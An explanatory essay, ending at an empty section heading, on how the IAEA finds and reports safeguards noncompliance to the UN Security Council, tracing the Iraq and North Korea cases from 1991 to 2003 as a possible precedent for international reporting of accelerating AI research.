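# How the IAEA reports safeguards noncompliance to the UN Security Council, and what that precedent means for warnings about self-accelerating AI research

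## How a safeguards finding can reach the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs checks, called safeguards, that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Inspectors visit reactors, fuel plants and stores under confidentiality rules, so most of what they learn stays inside the Agency. But the Agency's founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, requires it to tell its members and the United Nations Security Council when it finds that a state has broken its commitments.

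The nuclear field has the longest record of what happens when a body that works in confidence finds something it must tell its members. In *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), the former Australian diplomat Trevor Findlay counted eight states that IAEA staff had brought before the Agency's governing body for violations, more cases than all other multilateral arms control bodies had handled together. Some proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence would put an international body in a similar position, holding developers' confidential evidence that AI systems had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI systems. No body appears to have that role yet, so the nuclear cases are the nearest working example.

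### What the Agency inspects, and why states accept it

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges each member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow a 1972 model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, usually cited as INFCIRC/153. Under the model, the state accepts safeguards on all uranium, thorium and plutonium in its peaceful nuclear activities, except material still in mining or ore processing. It keeps accounts of this material and reports them to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the accounts with the operator's records, make their own measurements, take samples, and install seals and surveillance equipment so that moving material between visits would leave a trace.

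Safeguards are meant to detect diversion in time to respond. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so the Agency does not have to prove what a state wanted the material for. For many years inspectors concentrated on what states had declared. Iraq's hidden weapons programme and later events in North Korea showed the weakness of this approach, as the IAEA acknowledged in a text on strengthened safeguards. In May 1997 its Board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider information and access.

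Governments rarely allow inspection on this scale. The NPT makes it a condition of membership, and in return members keep a recognised right to civilian nuclear energy and get some assurance about their neighbours. INFCIRC/153 also limits the burden on states. Inspections must not hamper a state's economic development, and routine visits must be kept to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. A state can reject individual inspectors and send its own officials along on any visit. The Agency must also "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets; a government that expected its plant designs to leak would have much less reason to accept inspection.

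### From the inspector to the Board

When an inspector finds that a plant's records do not match the state's reports, agency staff call the mismatch a discrepancy. They class it as an anomaly if it involves a "significant quantity" of material, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Broken seals and refused access also count as anomalies. Many of these cases turn out to be equipment failures or bookkeeping errors, and the inspector may resolve them on the spot with the plant's operator.

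If that fails, the inspector briefs a section head in Vienna, and the case goes up to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards, who runs the inspection department. By Findlay's account, this official decides in practice whether a case is credible enough to take higher. The Deputy Director General also gives the Director General, the head of the Agency, a monthly list of open discrepancies and anomalies, so a serious case seldom comes as a surprise. The Director General can summon the state's ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital. If the state gives an explanation and inspectors confirm it, the case may go no further.

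Staff have good reasons to work this way. Many breaches are inadvertent, and a public accusation that proves wrong would damage the Agency as well as the state. But the process takes time, and Olli Heinonen, a former head of the safeguards department, complained to Findlay that postponing a report to the Board could let a guilty state fix the problem before inspectors came back.

A case that survives these stages goes to the Board of Governors, the Agency's 35-state policy body. The outgoing Board designates the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The Director General may begin with an oral report, and inspectors may brief governors on technical points before a written report follows. The accused state can take part in the discussion and may even hold a seat on the Board. Only the Board can make a formal finding of noncompliance, meaning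 that the state has breached its safeguards agreement. The Agency's staff, called the Secretariat, supply facts and assessments for the governments to judge.

### What the treaties require

Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the formal sequence in a few lines, using "shall" at every step. Inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who "shall thereupon transmit the ..." to the Board of Governors. The Board must call on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and it "shall report the non-compliance to all members and to the Security Council", as well as to the UN General Assembly. Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*, breaks the article into steps and notes that the Board can take the last three in sequence or all at once.

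The Board itself can impose only modest penalties. If the state does not correct matters within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off Agency assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The members may also suspend the state's membership rights. The article uses the term "recipient State" because its drafters had in mind projects that the Agency would supply, and the threat of losing that support means little to a country that built its own plants. Findlay adds that the Board has tended to avoid these penalties for fear that the state would leave the Agency, and perhaps the NPT as well.

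Article III.B.4 separately requires the Agency to notify the Council when its work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council". This duty applies to matters of international peace and security even if no one has established the breach that would trigger Article XII.C. Findlay suggests that the Agency could use Article III.B.4 where a state left the NPT as a prelude to building weapons, or where governments had strong suspicions but no conclusive evidence.

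The Board has tended to treat the two duties as one. Peter Jenkins, a former British envoy to the Agency, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* that governors first ask whether a case has implications for peace and security, and make a finding of noncompliance when they think it does. Findlay objects that this judgment belongs to the Council, which has no fixed definition of a threat to peace for the Board to apply. Jenkins describes what governors do more accurately, and the texts leave them room to do it. An unofficial copy of what appears to be the IAEA Board's June 2025 resolution on Iran still lists the duties separately, as a "report" under Article XII.C and a "notification" under Article III.B.4.

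Safeguards agreements set considerably looser reporting requirements than the Statute. The two relevant paragraphs of INFCIRC/153 do not use the word "non-compliance". Under paragraph 18, the Board can decide that some action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification and demand it without delay, even if the state has opened a formal dispute. The Board does not have to notify the Security Council when it does this.

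Paragraph 19 provides the route to the Security Council. If the Board finds that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to explosives, it "may make the reports" for which Article XII.C provides. The Board does not have to conclude that the state diverted anything, only that the Agency cannot rule diversion out. A locked building or missing operating records can therefore support a report to the Council, and withholding the decisive evidence does not protect a state from being reported. The Board must also weigh the assurance that existing safeguards already provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but paragraph 22 excludes the Board's findings under paragraph 19.

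Inspectors can investigate a gap before it leads to such a finding. If the Agency considers the state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which is either additional to the routine visits or at places they do not cover. The Agency and the state must consult first, and the state must agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the Board can use paragraph 18 to demand access as an urgent matter. A further refusal makes it clear that the Agency cannot carry out its verification.

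Jenkins points out that an inability to verify can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, verification has failed because the state withheld cooperation. On the wide reading, inspectors lack sufficient grounds to state that no diversion took place. The narrow reading leaves out a good deal, since by Jenkins's count states had withheld cooperation in only three of the five cases that had reached the Council. The wide reading could cover states that nobody suspects, because it is hard to prove in any state that no diversion took place.

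When the IAEA reports that it cannot verify non-diversion, it is not necessarily accusing a state of a breach. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify non-diversion at one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, but made clear that he was not alleging a breach. Both reactors were under older agreements that covered single facilities. The Pakistani plant had begun to use domestic fuel outside safeguards, and a similar problem had arisen in India. Both governments accepted additional safeguards, and the Agency regained its ability to verify.

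Lawyers disagree about whether the "shall" in the Statute or the "may" in the safeguards agreements governs. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA legal adviser whose argument Findlay reports, holds that the agreements govern, because the Statute's safeguards provisions take effect only through agreements with individual states, some of which are not members of the Agency. Others answer that the Statute binds the Agency whatever it agrees with a state, and that paragraph 19 itself refers back to Article XII.C. In November 2003 the Agency's legal office concluded that the Board could act without a finding of noncompliance and that reporting such a finding to the Council was discretionary. The office did not share this conclusion with the Board.

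The dispute may have limited practical effect, because even under the strict reading the Board must report only noncompliance that it "finds" to have occurred. Governors who want to avoid a report can therefore delay the finding. They can also make the finding and delay the report, since Article XII.C sets no deadline. The Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025 but did not adopt the separate resolution needed to report that breach to the Council until September 2026 (*The Express Tribune*, 2026).

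### Who may know

Article VII.F of the Statute prohibits the Director General and his staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn in their work. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 goes further and bars the Agency from passing safeguards information to "any State, organization or person", except the Board and staff who need it for their duties. Even they may receive specific details "only to the extent necessary". The Agency may publish summarised information about a state's nuclear material if the Board decides to and the state agrees.

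An inspector who finds something alarming may therefore lawfully report it only to superiors within the Agency. Telling a home government or a newspaper would break the rules. The inspected state is told early, since paragraph 90 requires the Agency to inform it of inspection results and the conclusions drawn from them. Paragraph 5 does not list the Security Council among the permitted recipients. On a plain reading, specific findings about a state reach the Council because the Board has decided to make a report, and the Board's vote is the point where confidential information can lawfully leave the Agency.

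Reports to the Board are initially restricted, and how many become public varies by case. By Findlay's approximate count up to 2015, all 53 written reports on Iran were public, compared with 23 of 57 on North Korea, and the first report on North Korea remained secret. In the Indian and Pakistani episode, the Agency's published annual report mentioned the problem without naming either country.

The Agency is also limited by its use of intelligence, which governments sometimes provide on condition that it not share it, because disclosure could expose an agent or a satellite's capabilities. The accused state then has trouble answering evidence it has not seen, and the Secretariat has to judge the motives of whoever supplied it.

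Lesser breaches usually surface in the Safeguards Implementation Report, which the Director General presents to the Board every June. The Board first asked for such a report in 1974. It contains the Agency's conclusion for each state, a section on the serious cases and an account of difficulties that inspectors met, though it rarely names the states responsible for minor ones. The Agency does not publish it in full. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a copy of which appeared on the website Arms Control Law, invites the Board to release only the general statement of conclusions, with its background and summary. Findlay argues that the whole report should be published because general assessments have hidden some states' troubling records. His case is strong for repeated obstruction, since other members can hardly press a state to stop something they never hear about,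 but weaker for facility details, which governments handed over on the promise of secrecy.

### What the Council can do with a report

Unlike the Board, the Council can act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to impose sanctions binding on every UN member and, at the extreme, to authorise military force. It does not have to use these powers when it receives a report. It may ignore the report, or its president may issue a non-binding statement. It may also pass a resolution asking the state to cooperate and the Director General to report back, then add sanctions in later resolutions if the state refuses. Each new demand gives inspectors more to check. The General Assembly also receives the Board's report, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

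The Security Council has fifteen members. A resolution on anything beyond procedure needs nine votes, and it fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution can abstain without blocking it. Under Article VI of the Statute, the IAEA Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, and nobody has a veto. Governments outvoted at the Board can therefore still prevail at the Council. When the Board voted in September 2026 to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions, the three opponents included Russia and China, either of which could block a new sanctions resolution alone. Findlay thinks the prospect of an unpredictable Council subject to the veto is one reason the Board may prefer to keep handling a case itself.

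### Two contested words

"Noncompliance" has no agreed legal definition. The Secretariat's glossary, which has no legal force, defines it only as a "violation" of a safeguards agreement and gives broad examples. Findlay attributes the gap to governments' caution, since any state that helps write a precise rule knows that others may later apply it to that state. Jenkins defends the vagueness because a definition might omit dangerous conduct that its drafters had not foreseen, which governors could then decline to report, and because governors would lose the freedom to give a state time for diplomacy. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) disagrees, warning that unclear and inconsistent use of the term could harm the credibility of safeguards. It treats noncompliance as a material breach, which can consist of diversion or a refusal to cooperate, and accepts that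 inability to verify may suffice for a finding. Several specialists have proposed guidelines or automatic reporting, but the Board has adopted neither.

Newspapers and some Directors General commonly say that the Board "refers" a state to the Security Council. The Agency's lawyers dislike the verb because it implies that the Board hands over the case and is done with it. The Statute uses "report". After a report, the safeguards agreement stays in force, inspectors keep their duties, and the Board can keep demanding answers while the Council deliberates. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes two cases, Romania and Libya, in which the Board reported a state "for information purposes only" and the Council took no action. Findlay had noted a year earlier that "report" is also ambiguous, since a person can report the weather or report a crime to the police.

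## Iraq and North Korea, 1991 to 1994

### Iraq, and the search beyond declared sites

The Board made its first finding of noncompliance in July 1991, in unusual circumstances. After a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council adopted resolution 687, requiring Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The Council relied on intelligence from member governments and did not wait for the IAEA to find a breach. It gave the nuclear inspections to Hans Blix, then Director General, rather than to the Agency as a body. According to Findlay, the United States in particular wanted to keep decisions away from the Board, where Iraq held a seat.

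Blix went to the Board anyway, since Iraq's safeguards agreement was with the Agency. After two inspections he told the governors that Iraq had kept nuclear material out of safeguards. The Board found Iraq in noncompliance by 31 votes to 1, with Iraq opposed and Cuba, Nigeria and Tunisia abstaining, and reported the breach to the Council, which already knew of it. In August 1991 another inspection team discovered that Iraq had separated plutonium. Robert Gallucci, deputy head of the UN commission that worked alongside the IAEA, told the Council directly without waiting for Blix's approval.

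Iraq had hidden this work while inspectors were visiting the material it declared, and the Agency drew heavy criticism. *Bomb Brigades*, a 1993 Time article, attributed the Agency's firmness towards North Korea to the hope of avoiding a similar embarrassment. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the Agency's right to special inspections, though it expected them to be rare. The Agency also improved its laboratory methods and began to accept satellite pictures from governments. But it had never demanded a special inspection at an undeclared site. It carried out a special inspection in Romania in May 1992 at the request of the new government, which wanted to reveal a tiny plutonium experiment by the old regime.

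### What the samples showed in North Korea

North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. It tried to attach political conditions, and the agreement did not enter into force until 10 April 1992, nearly five years after the deadline (Fischer 1997, *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*).

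On 4 May 1992 North Korea sent the IAEA its Initial Report, the inventory from which all later accounting starts. It listed a small working reactor at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre, a fuel factory, two much larger reactors under construction and a nearly finished plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Fischer estimates that the smaller of the two unfinished reactors could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

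The Radiochemical Laboratory was a reprocessing plant. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium in the fuel turns into plutonium, and reprocessing dissolves the used fuel to separate the plutonium from a large volume of radioactive waste. North Korea said it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, using damaged rods from the small reactor. It showed inspectors the plutonium, which by Fischer's account weighed less than 100 grams.

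Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium has several isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights, and the share of heavier ones grows the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Reprocessing leaves a little plutonium in the waste, so if both samples came from one operation on one batch of fuel, their isotope proportions should match. One plutonium isotope decays into americium, which reprocessing removes, so the amount of americium in separated plutonium indicates roughly how long ago someone purified it.

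From July 1992 the results no longer fit North Korea's account. Blix explained the problem to the Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) later published. The waste contained traces of plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the plutonium it had declared must have produced waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the plutonium and the waste to two gloves that do not match, so each must have a partner somewhere else. The analyses also pointed to several reprocessing operations, but North Korea admitted to one.

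The Agency could not tell how much plutonium was undeclared. A sample shows what kind of fuel the waste came from, but not how much fuel went through the plant. Blix said the undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms". By Fischer's figures a warhead takes about five to eight kilograms, so the amount could have been anything from enough for a laboratory experiment to most of what a bomb needs.

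Waste from plutonium separation offered the best chance of settling the matter. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix told the Council that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste, which needs a purpose-built store. Inspectors who found such a store and sampled the waste could estimate how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

North Korea gave an innocent explanation in a paper that the United Nations (1995) circulated for an NPT conference. It said that solution from an early extraction experiment had gone into the waste tank, and that it had told Blix so in May 1992. Blix recalled hearing on that visit about an experiment in 1975 to 1977 that yielded a few grams. A mixture of old and new waste might account for the unfamiliar traces in the tank, but it is harder to see how such a mixture would account for the missing waste. Samples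 from a hidden store could have tested the explanation.

### Seven months in private

For seven months the Agency tried to settle the matter directly with North Korea. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces much of the correspondence. Inspectors took more samples and asked for operating records. In September 1992 North Korea let Agency officials briefly visit two places at Nyongbyon. One had nothing to do with nuclear work, and the other looked like a one-storey building where the army kept equipment.

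Satellite pictures from the United States, a member state, contradicted the earlier account of that building. Images from its construction showed a lower storey that earth and landscaping had since hidden. Pictures taken that autumn showed people covering a second suspected waste site, erasing the road to it and planting trees and shrubs on top. Blix noted that the layout closely resembled that of a waste site near Baghdad that his inspectors already knew.

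Blix met North Korea's atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 1992 and asked for access to both sites. He presented this as a visit under the minister's earlier invitation, which he thought would be less dramatic for North Korea than a special inspection. The North Koreans answered that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but they did not refuse. Neither later cables nor a senior IAEA team's visit to Pyongyang in January 1993 led to an agreement.

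North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the Agency was using information from a third party. The Agency answered that military use could not exempt a site where it had reason to expect nuclear waste, and that its doubts had begun with a mismatch between its own samples and North Korea's figures. This is a good answer, because the mismatch would have existed without the satellite pictures. The pictures showed inspectors where to look but could not prove that anyone had made plutonium. North Korea still had some reason to worry, since an enemy's intelligence service was in effect proposing which of its military sites foreigners should enter. Its government said that a demand for one site would lead to a demand for another. Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would protect military secrets, so long as inspectors could still take samples.

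On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of the two sites and listed the discrepancies in an annex. North Korea later complained that he had done so one day after the latest inspection team returned to Vienna, before it could recalculate its results. The interval was short, but the dispute was already seven months old, and Blix met Choi and his experts again on the weekend of 20 and 21 February, before the Board took up the case. They supplied some data on the small reactor but offered no access to the two sites.

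### The closed session and the notice of withdrawal

Blix reported the deadlock at the Board's regular meeting of 22 to 25 February. Governors met in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards information. Officials explained the sample results and showed them the satellite pictures. According to Findlay, this was the first time the Board had seen US intelligence. North Korea's ambassador also saw the pictures and called them fake.

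Brazil, China, India and Russia had been reluctant to order a special inspection, but on 25 February the Board adopted its resolution without a vote. It declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month.

On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. It blamed the resumption of Team Spirit, a joint US and South Korean military exercise, and the Board's demand to inspect North Korean military sites. It also predicted that if it refused the inspections, the United States would take the matter to the Security Council and seek collective sanctions. A few days later Choi accused Blix of having "internationalized" the matter by giving the alleged discrepancies to member states without North Korea's consent. If Choi meant the Board, the safeguards agreement did not support him, since it lets the Agency inform governors.

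A state must give three months' notice to leave the NPT, and Blix replied that the safeguards agreement would stay in force until that period ended. The Board met again on 18 March and confirmed this, still without a vote. Blix warned Choi that he would have to report noncompliance at the end of the month unless North Korea let inspectors in. On 30 March Choi offered to consult on the safeguards agreement but refused to discuss special inspections.

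### The finding and report of 1 April 1993

Blix reported to the Board that North Korea had breached its duty to cooperate by refusing ordinary inspections and access to the information and locations that the Board had declared essential and urgent. He did not say that North Korea had diverted plutonium, but because of these refusals the Agency could not verify that it hadn't.

On this basis, the Board found on 1 April that North Korea was in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement and that the Agency was unable to verify non-diversion. It decided to report both matters to the Security Council, the General Assembly and all IAEA members. The Board described the report as "required by" Article XII.C and "in accordance with" the corresponding article of the safeguards agreement, so that the report had a legal basis whichever text governed.

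This time the Board voted, 28 to 2 with 4 abstentions. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The governors had agreed unanimously to demand access, but not to refer North Korea's refusal to the Security Council. The Independent wrote at the time that the report might merely expose how little pressure other countries could put on North Korea, since China was almost the only state with influence there. China also held a veto in the Council.

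### What resolution 825 asked for and left out

On 31 January 1992, at a meeting of heads of state and government, the members of the Security Council declared that they would take "appropriate measures" when the IAEA notified them of violations. The Council's first response to the report on North Korea was a statement by its president on 8 April 1993, which only expressed concern and encouraged the Agency to keep trying.

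After more than a month of consultations, the Council adopted resolution 825 on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal, honour its treaty obligations and comply with its safeguards agreement. It asked Blix to keep consulting and report back, and it encouraged other governments to help find a solution. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII, set a deadline or mention sanctions, and said only that it would consider further action if necessary. The Independent reported that the resolution's drafters had chosen the wording to avoid a Chinese veto, and that North Korea said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

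On 11 June 1993, one day before North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was due to take effect, American negotiators persuaded it to suspend the withdrawal and accept inspection of the seven sites it had declared. The IAEA held that North Korea was still a full party to the treaty and owed full inspections, but North Korea claimed a unique status between membership and withdrawal, in which it would allow only enough inspection to preserve "continuity of safeguards". In September 1993, in an exchange that the United Nations circulated, Choi told Blix that the nuclear issue was political and that the IAEA should not insist on inspection alone.

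North Korea then used its talks with Washington to argue against the inspectors. In a February 1994 message, Gallucci, who now led the American delegation, described the inspections in question as checks that no material had gone missing since the last full inspections. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea argued that the United States had thereby accepted more limited inspections than the safeguards agreement provides for. Blix had already told the Board in December 1993 that safeguards no longer gave "any meaningful assurance" even about the declared sites. The General Assembly had voted 140 to 1 to urge North Korea to cooperate, with no visible effect.

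In February 1994 the IAEA and North Korea agreed on a list of inspection tasks, but when inspectors arrived in March, North Korea stopped them from completing the work at the reprocessing plant. The Board protested to the Council, whose president asked North Korea to let the inspectors finish. North Korea later allowed some of the work as a "special exception" in view of progress in its talks with the United States.

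### The fuel rods

The fuel inside the small reactor was the other large body of evidence about the missing plutonium. North Korea said that this was the reactor's first load, in which case the rods should have shown signs of irradiation over the reactor's whole working life. Much less irradiation would have meant that someone had removed an earlier load, leaving its plutonium unaccounted for. To find out, inspectors needed to select particular rods during unloading, keep them apart and secure them for later measurement. Neutron exposure varies across a reactor, so measuring a rod from an unknown position reveals little about the whole load.

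The Agency had explained these requirements in February 1993, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994). On 19 April 1994 North Korea announced that it would refuel the reactor soon, and on 12 May it told the Agency that it had already started. Blix called this a serious violation. An IAEA team spent three days in North Korea late that month without reaching agreement, and calculated that at the current pace, within days it would be too late to secure suitable rods.

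On 30 May the Council's president urged North Korea to unload the fuel in a way that kept later measurements possible. Like resolution 825 a year earlier, the statement attached no consequences for noncompliance. The Agency proposed three ways to unload the fuel and concluded that none posed technical or safety problems. North Korea preferred its own method, which the Agency rejected because it would not have revealed whether the rods were the original load. By early June Blix reported that the opportunity for those measurements was irreversibly lost.

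The Board could impose a penalty of its own. On 10 June 1994 it found that North Korea was continuing "to widen its non-compliance" and suspended the Agency's non-medical assistance to the country. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA, citing the Board's resolution, and declared that the inspectors would have nothing more to do there. Leaving the Agency did not end the safeguards agreement, which depended on North Korea's membership of the NPT.

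### The Agreed Framework

On 16 June the United States proposed that the Council impose sanctions in stages. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. That week the former US president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and met Kim Il Sung, the country's leader. He returned with a North Korean offer to stop refuelling and reprocessing and to let inspectors stay, in exchange for diplomatic recognition, a US promise not to attack, and access to American reactor technology. Kim died soon afterwards, but formal talks reopened in Geneva in August, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994.

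North Korea agreed to stay in the NPT, freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and eventually dismantle them. The United States would organise a consortium to supply two large light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons plutonium. The reactors would cost about $4 billion, with a target date of 2003. Until then, the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil. Both sides would ease trade restrictions and move towards diplomatic relations.

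Under the Framework, North Korea did not have to resolve the IAEA's original question about its Initial Report until a significant portion of the new reactors was complete, though it had to do so before the key nuclear parts arrived. Fischer estimated that inspectors would wait at least five to seven years to enter the two suspected waste sites. In November 1994 the Council asked the Agency to monitor the freeze, and the Board agreed. Mohamed ElBaradei, a senior official under Blix who later succeeded him, disliked the arrangement because North Korea was still bound by its safeguards agreement but the Framework allowed it not to fulfil it, which left the country in automatic noncompliance.

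### Did the report work?

Some evidence supports the view that the report worked by bringing the United States into negotiations. Private exchanges had failed for seven months, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal one month after the Council passed a resolution encouraging governments to seek a solution. The Board's findings also made sanctions a credible next step in June 1994. They let Washington present its proposal as a response to a multilateral judgment, which helped somewhat even though the Council never voted on sanctions.

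But North Korea's withdrawal notice had set its own deadline, and the United States secured a suspension one day before it, so the Americans might well have started talks without an IAEA report. North Korea wanted reactors, oil and security assurances, which had to come from the United States and its allies rather than the Council. Critics in the United States complained that North Korea was getting these for stopping something it should never have begun, though Fischer noted that none of them offered a credible alternative.

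The Board's report could not have provoked North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 and the Board did not report the country to the Security Council until 1 April. The prospect of a report may have helped to provoke it. North Korea's own statement supports this, but it also complained of the military exercise and the inspection demand, and nobody outside the government could tell which mattered most. The link between the Board's action and North Korea's response is much clearer in June 1994, when the Board cut off assistance and North Korea left the Agency within three days. The cutoff did North Korea little harm and gave it an occasion to leave, although it let the inspectors stay after Carter's visit.

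The critics are right that the plutonium question stayed open. Two years after the Framework, Blix (1996) told the Council that there had been no progress on preserving the information needed to check North Korea's first declaration. The Board's report to the Council did not cause this, since North Korea had closed the waste sites to sampling before the Board acted. But the escalation can fairly be criticized for giving the Agency no way to save the fuel evidence. By May 1994 the case had been before the Council for a year and North Korea was in talks with the United States, yet North Korea still unloaded the reactor fuel.

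Fischer's reading of American policy explains the result better than either claim. He concluded that the United States could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, but could not accept further separation, even under inspection. The Framework did much to prevent further separation by halting reactors that could have made plutonium for several warheads every year. But it left the reprocessing plant standing, and North Korea used the plant to start again when it left the NPT for good in 2003.

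## North Korea since 2002

### How the freeze ended

For eight years after the Agreed Framework, inspectors at Nyongbyon confirmed that the reactors and the reprocessing plant stayed shut, but they got no closer to explaining the plutonium missing from North Korea's 1992 declaration. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, 17 rounds of technical talks produced no progress on the main issues. In September 2000 the Secretariat estimated that it would need three to four years to check the declaration, but North Korea refused to discuss the work. The Framework required North Korea to comply fully before key nuclear parts for its new reactors were delivered, which the consortium building the reactors expected to happen in mid-2005. To finish in time, the check had to begin by mid-2002 at the latest.

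On 16 October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that can sustain an explosion, so it can provide material for a bomb without a reactor or a reprocessing plant. The frozen plants at Nyongbyon were all part of the plutonium route. The Agency had not discovered the enrichment programme. It wrote to North Korea twice that week to ask whether the American account was accurate, but North Korea did not reply. On 29 November the Board adopted a resolution demanding an answer. North Korea's foreign minister wrote back that his government could not accept the resolution, and he did not address the question about enrichment. The consortium had meanwhile decided to stop deliveries of heavy fuel oil from December.

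On 12 December North Korea told Mohamed ElBaradei, by then Director General, that it was lifting the freeze, and asked the Agency to remove its seals and cameras. In the letters in the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), North Korea held that the freeze came from its agreement with Washington and did not concern the Agency. ElBaradei replied that the 1992 safeguards agreement applied to the same plants whether or not the freeze continued. He proposed a meeting of experts to arrange the move to ordinary inspections, and warned that removing the equipment unilaterally would breach the safeguards agreement.

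North Korea began cutting the IAEA's seals without waiting for a meeting. On 21 December inspectors reported that it had cut most of the seals at the small reactor. The next day it cut those at the storage pond, which held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods removed from the reactor in 1994. By 24 December it had also cut the seals at the fuel factory and the reprocessing plant. According to an IAEA account, North Korean staff covered the cameras and turned them to the wall, and about a hundred officials and workers watched the dismantling. The inspectors recovered the recordings from 15 cameras. North Korea ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and the last two prepared to leave on 31 December.

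The rods were the most urgent concern. Senator Joseph Biden said that reprocessing them would let North Korea build four to five more weapons within months (Los Angeles Times, 2002).

### The last warning and the withdrawal

ElBaradei reported to the Board on 30 December that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material. That alone allowed the Board to refer the case to the Security Council, but he recommended a final warning first. On 6 January 2003 the Board adopted one by consensus, stating that North Korea would be in "further non-compliance" unless it let the Agency restore its safeguards. The Board asked ElBaradei to report back urgently but set no date, as the Washington File (2003), a US government news service, noted.

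Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective 11 January. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Most other governments counted three months from the new announcement, which gave a date of 10 April. If they were right, the safeguards agreement still bound North Korea when the Board took up the case again in February.

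### The report of 12 February 2003

The Board met in emergency session on 12 February, declared North Korea in further noncompliance and reported it to the Security Council and the General Assembly. According to the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003), 31 governors voted in favour and none against, while Cuba and Russia abstained. China, which had voted against the 1993 report, neither opposed this one nor abstained. In remarks carried by PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Sends North Korea Nuclear Issue to U.N. Security Council* (2003), ElBaradei said that North Korea's "chronic non-compliance" had left the Agency in a corner. The resolution also stressed the Board's desire for a peaceful outcome.

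The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council less than eight weeks after the country cut the first seal, whereas the 1993 report came about nine months after the first mismatched samples. There was little to argue about in 2003, since North Korea had disabled the equipment in front of inspectors and explained its actions in writing.

The Council first passed the Agency's letter to its members' experts. Weeks of consultation followed, in which China and Russia objected to the Council's involvement, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea’s Withdrawal From the NPT* (2003). The members first discussed the case themselves on 9 April, one day before the three months ran out. The United States wanted a formal statement condemning the withdrawal, the restart of the reactor and the preparations to reprocess plutonium. China and Russia opposed it because they feared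 it would escalate the crisis, RFE/RL (2003) reported. North Korea had said it would regard condemnation by the Council as a prelude to war. The Council's president told reporters that members had expressed concern and would follow developments, and that they planned no more talks on the case that month.

China and Russia also had more direct interests, since China supplied much of North Korea's aid and trade and Russia had economic interests in the region (Nautilus Institute, 2003). The United States was asking only for a condemnation at this stage, not for sanctions. Its ambassador, John Negroponte, called the result "an acceptable outcome" (Lederer, 2003), and Secretary of State Colin Powell said that diplomacy was making progress. American forces had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier. A commentary from North Korea's ruling party on 29 March cited the need to avoid Iraq's "miserable fate"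 as a reason for leaving the treaty.

In July the United States again sought a statement, and China and Russia blocked it again. Russia's deputy ambassador, Gennady Gatilov, said there was still time for diplomacy (VOA News, *China, Russia Block UN Anti-North Korea Statement*, 2003).

### From the report to resolution 1718

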